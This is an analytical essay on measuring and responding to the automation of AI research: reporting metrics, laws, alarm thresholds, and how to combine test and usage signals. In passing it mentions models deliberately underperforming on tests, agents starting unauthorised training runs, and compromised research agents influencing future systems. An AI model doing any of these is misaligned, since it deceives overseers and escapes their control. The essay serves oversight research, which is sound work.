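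A figure close to one of these metrics has since become public. It comes from a letter that AISI's leaders sent to the British prime minister on 30 November 2026, as summarised by Inc. Russia (2026). At the prices OpenAI charges customers, its agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay in September, or about two thirds of the combined total. The true share is probably lower, because running a model usually costs a company less than it charges, and the pay figure leaves out company stock. The figure also differs from the metric in the table, which counts all computing costs, including experiments and training.

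Some metrics can be misleading. Chan and colleagues list a falling number of researchers as a sign of automation, but they also expect human labour to become more valuable until automation is complete. A company could therefore hire more researchers until it no longer needs them.

Progress may also depend on a single task that only people can do, such as setting the research direction. Automating that task could greatly speed up research while barely changing the metrics. By Amdahl's law, raising AI's share of the work from 26% to 50% increases the maximum speed-up from 1.35x to 2x, while raising it from 95% to 99% increases the maximum from 20x to 100x. A regulator tracking AI's share of the work should therefore worry more about a gain of a few percentage points near 100% than about a large jump lower down.

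Several of the metrics measure oversight, or how well people understand the research and can correct it. The researchers are most concerned about the gap between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves. They say, for example, that it would be alarming if AI took part in more major decisions while defects in its work became more common. These metrics could give a warning even if research hadn't sped up. According to Inc. Russia, AISI makes the similar point that once AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies have to let other AI systems do the checking, and any errors those systems miss can affect the next models.

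Companies would collect most of this data themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations check the results or run the staff surveys with a standard method. That would improve on the informal Slack polls behind Anthropic's latest productivity figure. But the proposal sets no trigger level for any of the 14 metrics and leaves the choice of response to future research.

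### A common list of tasks

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) presents Epoch AI's proposed task list as a new way to track the automation of AI research. O\*NET breaks each occupation into tasks and records how important each one is, and economists already use it to estimate which jobs AI could affect. A shared task list for AI research would help make companies' figures comparable, because two reports that AI leads 40% of research mean the same thing only if both companies divide research into tasks in the same way.

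Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale for how much of a task AI does, but Anthropic decides what counts as a task and how much weight each one gets, so the index has only half of what such a comparison needs.

A fixed list would also go out of date. Automation creates new work, such as reading through agents' logs, and removes old work that researchers soon stop thinking of as part of their job. If Epoch AI updated the list every year, figures from different years would not be comparable. Statistical agencies usually handle this by measuring one period with both the old and new lists, so that analysts can join the two series.

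Better data may not settle the argument about where automation leads. Toner and colleagues found at their workshop that experts who disagree can each fit new evidence to their own view. If a company reported that AI now leads 60% of its research and that the pace hasn't changed, someone who expects explosive progress could say the last bottlenecks are about to disappear, while a skeptic could say the bottlenecks are holding, as predicted.

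This is a serious problem for any scheme in which people collect data first and decide what it means later. Both sides could avoid it by writing down beforehand which readings would change their minds. A sceptic might agree that if the pace of research doubled over a year, with computing power growing no faster than before, that would count against bottlenecks. The other side might agree that if AI led a growing share of the work for two years and the pace stayed constant, that would count in favour of bottlenecks. A government could then tie its response to readings that both sides had accepted as informative.

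### Who would receive the figures

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, goes further on reporting by asking policymakers to consider requiring companies to send standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who are senior figures at two of the companies that would have to report.

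The reports would cover three subjects. The first is how likely an explosion is, which depends on the bottlenecks and on how much research effort improves algorithms. To estimate the effect of research effort, governments would need to know how companies divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI agents, which companies don't publish. The second is whether an explosion has begun. The suggested signs are the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of progress, for instance in the efficiency of algorithms. The third is oversight, including how companies decide to use AI more widely in their own research and what incidents occur there.

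Of these, the signs of onset come closest to an early warning, but they combine a usage measure with a pace measure, both of which would change at about the same time as the acceleration or after it. They leave out capability tests, which the paper covers separately by suggesting that governments could require independent evaluation of AI systems before internal deployment. That would close the gap in Google's policy, which requires a full assessment only before external deployment.

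Governments could also require companies to let auditors work inside them. Chan and colleagues compare this to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were a voluntary, temporary version of this. An embedded auditor would depend less on the company's choice of figures and could notice when the company changed how it counted. The paper reserves the strictest duties for companies at the frontier of AI research skill, or above a threshold that policymakers would set.

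According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, US Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in August 2026. The bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. CAISI would have to test for this skill directly in its pre-deployment evaluations, and its staff could ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review.

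The bill combines a capability test with a usage measure, but the usage measure is narrow. According to the Indian Express' summary of METR's findings, most of Anthropic's speed-up came from researchers using AI as an assistant. A person usually checks such work, so a count of unreviewed work could stay low while the pace of research doubled. The count could also rise simply because a company stopped reviewing code that AI was already writing. Participation would remain voluntary, as Harrigan's office stressed, so a company with worrying figures could decline to share them.

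Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They found no systematic reporting on the share of research that companies have automated, the computing power companies give to experiments directed by AI, or how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated.

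Information on who proposed each idea would be the most valuable, because it comes closest to measuring how much of the acceleration is due to AI. A company could estimate this share by listing the changes that went into a new model, with the gain from each and who proposed it. Suppose the changes together make training 3x as efficient, with people's proposals accounting for 2.5x and AI's for 1.2x. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, AI contributed about 17% of the improvement. This estimate would leave out the help AI gives people in testing their own ideas, and it is hard to say who had an idea that came out of a long exchange between a researcher and a model.

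RAND also argues that reports would be useful even if research isn't speeding up. AI agents that do research inside a company have access to its most sensitive code, data and models, as a trusted employee would. Someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the company's future systems.

According to Inc. Russia, AISI plans to publish drafts of its own voluntary standards within weeks of its letter. They would cover the monitoring of frontier models, the transparency of automated research and the management of risks. AISI argues that standards are needed because developers currently decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often can't check whether they keep to their own limits. On the same day as the letter, AISI published its *Technical primer*, which discusses the evidence that governments and the public would need to keep track of AI research automation.

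AISI's letter, which uses figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, is an example of what a government can learn when companies share data. It reports that each OpenAI researcher directs agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays per day, a roughly twelvefold rise from about half a workday at the start of the year. OpenAI reported a lower figure for August, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. The letter's figure may be higher because it is more recent or because it counts only researchers, but without a shared definition a regulator can't tell. AISI also says that many of its statistics rest on the companies' own assessments, and that it doesn't know when or how much AI development will speed up.

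### What existing rules require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the law that comes closest to covering internal use. It requires each large developer to describe how it assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" (quoted in Chan and colleagues' March paper). The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any such assessments, by default every three months.

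But the law defines catastrophic risk by the potential harm from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. A company whose research has doubled in speed would have to report this under that definition only if it thought the speed-up contributed to such harm. The law also doesn't specify which figures a summary must contain, so a short summary could leave out as much as the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, which didn't show how close the company was to its own threshold.

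New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Faster AI research isn't a safety incident, so developers wouldn't have to report it.

In the European Union, companies can sign the general-purpose AI code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of its most capable models when the model goes on the market, by which time the company may have used it for research for months. The Act requires some disclosure of the computing power used for training, which many companies stopped publishing in 2024, but this doesn't include the computing power that agents use in research.

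Chan and colleagues conclude in their September paper that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They cite *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation*, a January 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper on how American and European rules treat systems that companies use only internally. Kwon and Casper identified three gaps: the scope of the rules can be unclear enough for internal systems to escape them, companies show compliance at one point in time although their internal systems keep changing, and regulators know much less than the companies do.

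Long gaps between reports are particularly damaging for an early warning. A February assessment of how much research Claude led at Anthropic would have been badly out of date by August. A quarterly report, the default in California, would have shown the rise if the law had required that figure.

### Thresholds and responses

In August 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, launched a project on thresholds for responding to AI self-improvement, with an $875,000 grant and in partnership with the Future of Life Institute. IST (2026) wrote at the time that there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. According to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, IST wants to find such thresholds with developers, evaluators and government bodies.

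The three responses shouldn't share a trigger, because a false alarm would do much more harm with some than with others. One that leads to closer monitoring wastes some staff time, while one that leads to a pause could set a company back by months. A government could therefore accept weak evidence for closer monitoring and demand strong evidence for a pause. IST also expects self-improvement to come from the combined effect of many gains in models, tools and the software that coordinates agents. If so, a threshold for a single model would miss much of it.

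*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at IFP, recommends that the government set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company exceeded one, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from its riskiest research. The company could use those resources to make further automation safer or to spread the benefits of existing AI faster.

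This is milder than a pause because the company's staff and processors keep working, so a company would have less reason to fear crossing the threshold. But it is hard to check that the company has really moved its staff and processors, because a project to make models better at finding bugs could count as safety work or as capability research. Inspectors would need something like Chan and colleagues' March metric on the division of computing power, and someone to judge how the company labels its projects.

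Fist and colleagues aren't certain that slowing AI research would do more good than harm. One of their criteria for any policy is that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. A trigger based on companies' own measurements could easily do that. Anthropic has published more about its acceleration than its competitors have, and METR has reported a doubled pace only at Anthropic, so Anthropic would probably set off such a trigger first, even if another company were moving just as fast.

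An earlier proposal, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), sets its condition in words. Its safeguards apply when AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate AI development". Developers should then still understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, such as by starting unauthorised training runs, and quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic developments. These responses are clear, but companies could disagree for a long time about what counts as "significantly". By most readings, Anthropic had met the condition by the autumn of 2026, yet its own policy threshold for acceleration was still in dispute.

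Chan and colleagues' September paper offers governments a longer list of responses, such as making continued development conditional on adequate safety measures, limiting capability gains within a given period, and preparing ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. A limit on capability gains would need a numerical threshold, and the agency enforcing it would need a measure of pace that it trusted. The paper warns that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. It also recommends that governments prepare before there is clear evidence of an explosion, because normal policymaking would be too slow once one had started.

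The clearest thresholds are still in the companies' own policies, such as Anthropic's doubling and OpenAI's fivefold pace. Outside researchers have good reason to hesitate to set their own, since nobody knows at what test score or usage share research speeds up, and the September paper calls it tricky even to define an intelligence explosion. But if a government waits for certainty, the companies will choose both the threshold and the figures they measure against it. The government could instead set a provisional threshold that triggers only closer monitoring, and revise it as data comes in.

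The table compares the main proposals for reporting and response with the rules that already exist.

| Proposal or rule | Signal | Recipient | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bare Minimum Mitigations*, April 2025 | AI agents automating or accelerating AI development | Home governments | In words: "significantly" | Disclosure and internal safeguards |
| Chan and colleagues, March 2026 | Fourteen metrics, including tests and usage | Auditors, and governments in confidence | None | Left to future work |
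| Fist and colleagues, August 2026 | Severe risk from automated AI research | US government | To be set | Incentives to move resources to safer work |
| IST, August 2026 | To be agreed | Developers, evaluators and governments | Aim of the project | Monitoring, coordinated action or a pause |
| House bill, August 2026 | Tests, and work done without human review | CAISI | None reported | None reported |
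| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI's share of research, and pace of progress | Governments and auditors | Left to policymakers | Several options, including limits on capability gains |
| AISI's planned standards | Transparency of automated research, among others | Not yet published | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| California's SB 53 | Companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | None for research speed | None for research speed |
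| New York's RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents | State government | None for research speed | None for research speed |
| EU code of practice | Safety report on each of the most capable models | EU AI Office | None for research speed | None for research speed |

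## How should the two signals be combined into one alarm?

Suppose a regulator has set one threshold for a test of AI research skill and another for the share of research that AI leads. It could act when either signal crosses its threshold, act only when both do, or act in stages, with mild steps when one crosses and stronger steps when both do.

### Either signal or both

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's research is accelerating. Capability tests cross their threshold in 90% of cases with acceleration and 40% of cases without it. Usage measures cross theirs in 70% of cases with acceleration and 10% of cases without it. These rates are invented, because only one company has an outside estimate of its acceleration, but they are consistent with test scores rising early for many reasons and usage rising later for fewer reasons.

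Suppose also that the errors are independent, so a mistake by one signal doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The "either" rule then misses a real acceleration only when both signals miss it, which happens 10% × 30% = 3% of the time. When there is no acceleration, it avoids a false alarm only if both signals do, which happens 60% × 90% = 54% of the time, so it gives false alarms in the other 46% of these cases. The "both" rule catches 90% × 70% = 63% of real accelerations and gives false alarms in 40% × 10% = 4% of the other cases. The table applies these rates to 1,000 cases, of which 200 are real accelerations.

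| Rule | Real accelerations caught (of 200) | False alarms (of 800) | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 180 | 320 | 36% |
| Usage alone | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| Either | 194 | 368 | 35% |
| Both | 126 | 32 | 80% |

An alarm that goes off when either signal does catches 14 more real accelerations than tests alone, but it adds 48 false alarms. An alarm that requires both signals is usually right when it goes off, but it misses more than a third of the real accelerations.

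The starting chance matters as much as the rule. An alarm from both signals would be right only 45% of the time if the starting chance were 5% instead of 20%, and 94% of the time if it were 50%. Given METR's findings, a regulator should start well above 20% for Anthropic.

### When the signals make the same mistakes

The two signals' errors are probably not independent, because companies use the same models to do the work and to rate it. Claude rates the research behind Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, including research that Claude did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk. If a company also uses its model to grade its research tests, a model that overrates AI-written work will inflate both signals.

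The signals can also share a cause. Companies train models heavily on coding tasks that a computer can grade, which raises test scores and encourages staff to hand over more code, even if coding wasn't slowing the research. Both signals can miss an acceleration if AI mostly helps people work faster, because a test of models working alone and a count of AI-led work may both fail to register it.

In the extreme case, tests raise an alarm every time usage does, whether the alarm is correct or false. An alarm that requires both signals then performs exactly like usage alone, and one that requires either signal performs exactly like tests alone.

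| Overlap between the signals | "Both" catches | "Both" gives false alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 63% | 4% | 80% |
| Halfway to complete | 66.5% | 7% | 70% |
| Complete | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| Complete for false alarms, by chance for real ones | 63% | 10% | 61% |

The rule performs worst in the last row, where it gives as many false alarms as usage alone and catches fewer real accelerations. A rater that overrates AI work could produce a case close to this one.

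In their March paper, Chan and colleagues recommend combining metrics because they "can compensate for each other's weaknesses". That works only if the metrics have different weaknesses. A regulator could make them differ by having outsiders run the tests, having people re-rate a random sample of the usage data, or using a measure that needs no rater, such as the computing power that internal agents consume.

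### Acting in stages

How sure a regulator has to be depends on what it plans to do. If *p* is the chance that the acceleration is real, acting is worthwhile when

**p > C ÷ (C + B)**

where *C* is the cost of acting needlessly and *B* is the benefit of acting when the acceleration is real. If a step costs 1 and brings a benefit of 10, it is worth taking above about 9%. If it costs 10 for the same benefit, it is worth taking only above 50%. With independent errors, the example gives these chances:

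| Signals above their level | Chance of real acceleration | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | Routine reports |
| Tests only | 16% | Cheap steps |
| Usage only | 23% | Cheap steps |
| Both | 80% | Costly steps |

The easy steps would begin in 97% of real accelerations, and the burdensome ones in only 4% of cases without an acceleration. Even in the worst row of the earlier table, an alarm from both signals is right 61% of the time, which is still enough to justify the burdensome steps.

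Low-burden steps should be easy to reverse. A regulator could ask for monthly instead of quarterly figures, or give outside testers access to unreleased models. Such access would go beyond METR's investigation of Anthropic. Brinsa notes that METR worked from records and interviews and neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. A regulator could also ask to be told on the day a model becomes available to most of the company's staff, when its effect on research can start to spread.

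Disruptive steps include the limits on scaling up that Chan and colleagues discuss in their September paper, such as pausing particular research workloads. Time lost to a delay is hard to recover because competitors keep working. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that holding back Claude Mythos from February to June probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

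Some steps fall in between. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next one, with exemptions for safety and security work. He also wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's latest unreleased models finished training roughly six weeks apart, so a 14-day wait would take up about a third of that interval. A 60-day wait would be longer than the interval, so the next model could finish training before staff had used the current one for research, although such a rule would probably lengthen the interval.

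Stages also make it possible to act on uncertain findings from outside reviewers. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's threshold, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. A finding like this is enough to trigger closer monitoring in a staged alarm, but would lead to no action if there were only one threshold.

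### Waiting can use up the lead time

The main objection to a staged alarm is that the acceleration may already have happened by the time usage confirms the test results. The 16% chance of real acceleration given for "tests only" assumes that usage has had time to rise. If usage has crossed its level in only 20% of real cases when the tests cross theirs, instead of 70%, that chance rises to 33%, and "both" catches only 18% of real accelerations at that point. Low usage just after a test alarm is therefore only weak evidence against a real acceleration.

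Anthropic had trouble confirming its own acceleration in time. According to Zinner, the company warned investors in its prospectus of 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had happened before, and it described much of its evidence as "derived from lagging indicators".

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before, Anthropic had said it didn't consider the model itself to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's pace and the second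 is about a single model.

Raising the alarm based on expected acceleration keeps it from coming too late but makes it harder to check. The filing didn't name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions.

Preparing the costly steps while waiting for confirmation also saves time. Suppose that confirming an alarm takes 4 months and preparing a limit on scaling up takes 6. Doing one after the other takes 10 months, longer than the 8 months of warning left after the reporting delay in the earlier example. Doing both at the same time takes 6 months.

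Anthropic's policy needs an earlier stage to prompt the company to start preparing safeguards months before it reaches its threshold. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. The monitoring plan, which the policy calls "eyes on everything", includes recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems.

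The same delay also allows more progress as research speeds up. In a model of fully automated research, Chan and colleagues estimate that software quality first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Eight months of waiting would cover the first two doublings, and another eight would cover about five more. Research isn't fully automated yet, and the model leaves out limits on computing power, so for now these figures are an upper range for the speed of progress.

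A deadline would help with the remaining delay. If test scores cross their alarm level and the company can't show within, say, three months that its models are doing little to speed up research, the regulator could move to the next stage anyway. The company has the data, so it should have to produce it. This would cause more false alarms, because showing that AI has little effect can be hard even when it's true.

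### When the signals disagree

High test scores with low usage can mean that the tests are weak, that staff are slow to adopt the model, or that the company is under-reporting usage. To tell these apart, outside testers could give the model a sample of research tasks that staff recently finished by hand, with the solutions removed. If the model fails most of them, the tests were probably too easy or too unlike real work. If it succeeds, the testers could check how much computing power internal agents use. A low figure suggests slow adoption, and a high one suggests under-reporting.

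Anthropic was in roughly this position in the winter of 2025–26, when its tests were nearly saturated but AI led hardly any of its research. The commentator quoted in wunan's post reasonably suspected that staff were exaggerating their productivity gains and that models still couldn't work alone for long. But Claude's share of the work then rose quickly, so slow handover explains the gap between test results and usage better than weak tests do.

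High usage with low test scores suggests poor elicitation, since staff may have learned to get more out of the model than the testers can. The testers can rerun the failed tasks with the company's internal tools and advice from its heaviest users. If the scores rise sharply, scores from earlier tests were probably too low as well. If they don't, the model may be deliberately underperforming on tests, or staff may be using it for work that matters little.

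Interviews can help with the last possibility. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. The extra experiments could be real acceleration, or they could produce little of value. Counting how many of them led to a change in the next model would show which. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, which neither signal would reveal.

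### Gaming

Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong test results for marketing and recruiting, and to omit weak ones. If a high score could lead to limits on research, companies would instead have a reason to look less capable. A company could give its models a smaller budget or fewer attempts on tests. It could also lower its count of AI-led work by having a person approve each step, so that the work counts as collaboration.

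The rules differ in how easily a company can defeat them. It can defeat "both" by suppressing one signal. If it halves the chance that usage crosses its level, from 70% to 35%, "both" catches 32% of real accelerations instead of 63%, while "either" still catches 93.5%. A staged rule has the same weakness as "both", because a company that hides its usage stays in the first stage. But it must admit outside testers during that stage, and they might discover what it's hiding.

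A regulator can also compare what a company tells different audiences. Tech Trenches cites the legal risk of making a false statement in a prospectus as a reason to believe that Anthropic really did delay a training run. Anthropic reported in such a filing that it had met its threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A regulator who read only the company's safety publications could have missed it.

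### Levels that go out of date

Fixed levels lose their meaning as tests saturate, tools improve and companies change how they count. Revising them is necessary, but it lets companies move a level just as they approach it. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research between its February and August risk reports, so the two reports' conclusions aren't directly comparable. The change may have been an improvement, but a reader can't tell from the August conclusion alone whether the models passed because of the new wording.

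A regulator could require one period of results under both the old and new wordings, as with a revised task list, and let a looser level take effect only after an outside reviewer approves it. It could also give each level an expiry date. If nobody renewed the level by then, the company would have to treat it as crossed and take the least burdensome steps, which would give the company a reason to keep the level current. A very short period would waste reviewers' time and a long one would leave old levels in place, so roughly the interval between major models seems sensible.

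### Who checks the figures

None of the rules works if the figures are wrong, and so far the companies have controlled what reviewers see and publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's November investigation had much more access, but Anthropic could still decline individual requests and redact the results.

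The same problem affects the response. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run the company postponed, or will see the new one. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. If an alarm leads to a pause, someone must be able to check the computing logs as well as the test scores.

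Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and have them monitor measures such as the share of research that Claude leads. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended the redactions, argues in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture. Evaluators inside the company could also run the tests with its best tools. For their findings to work as an alarm, they would need the right to tell the government, without first asking the company, that a level has been crossed.
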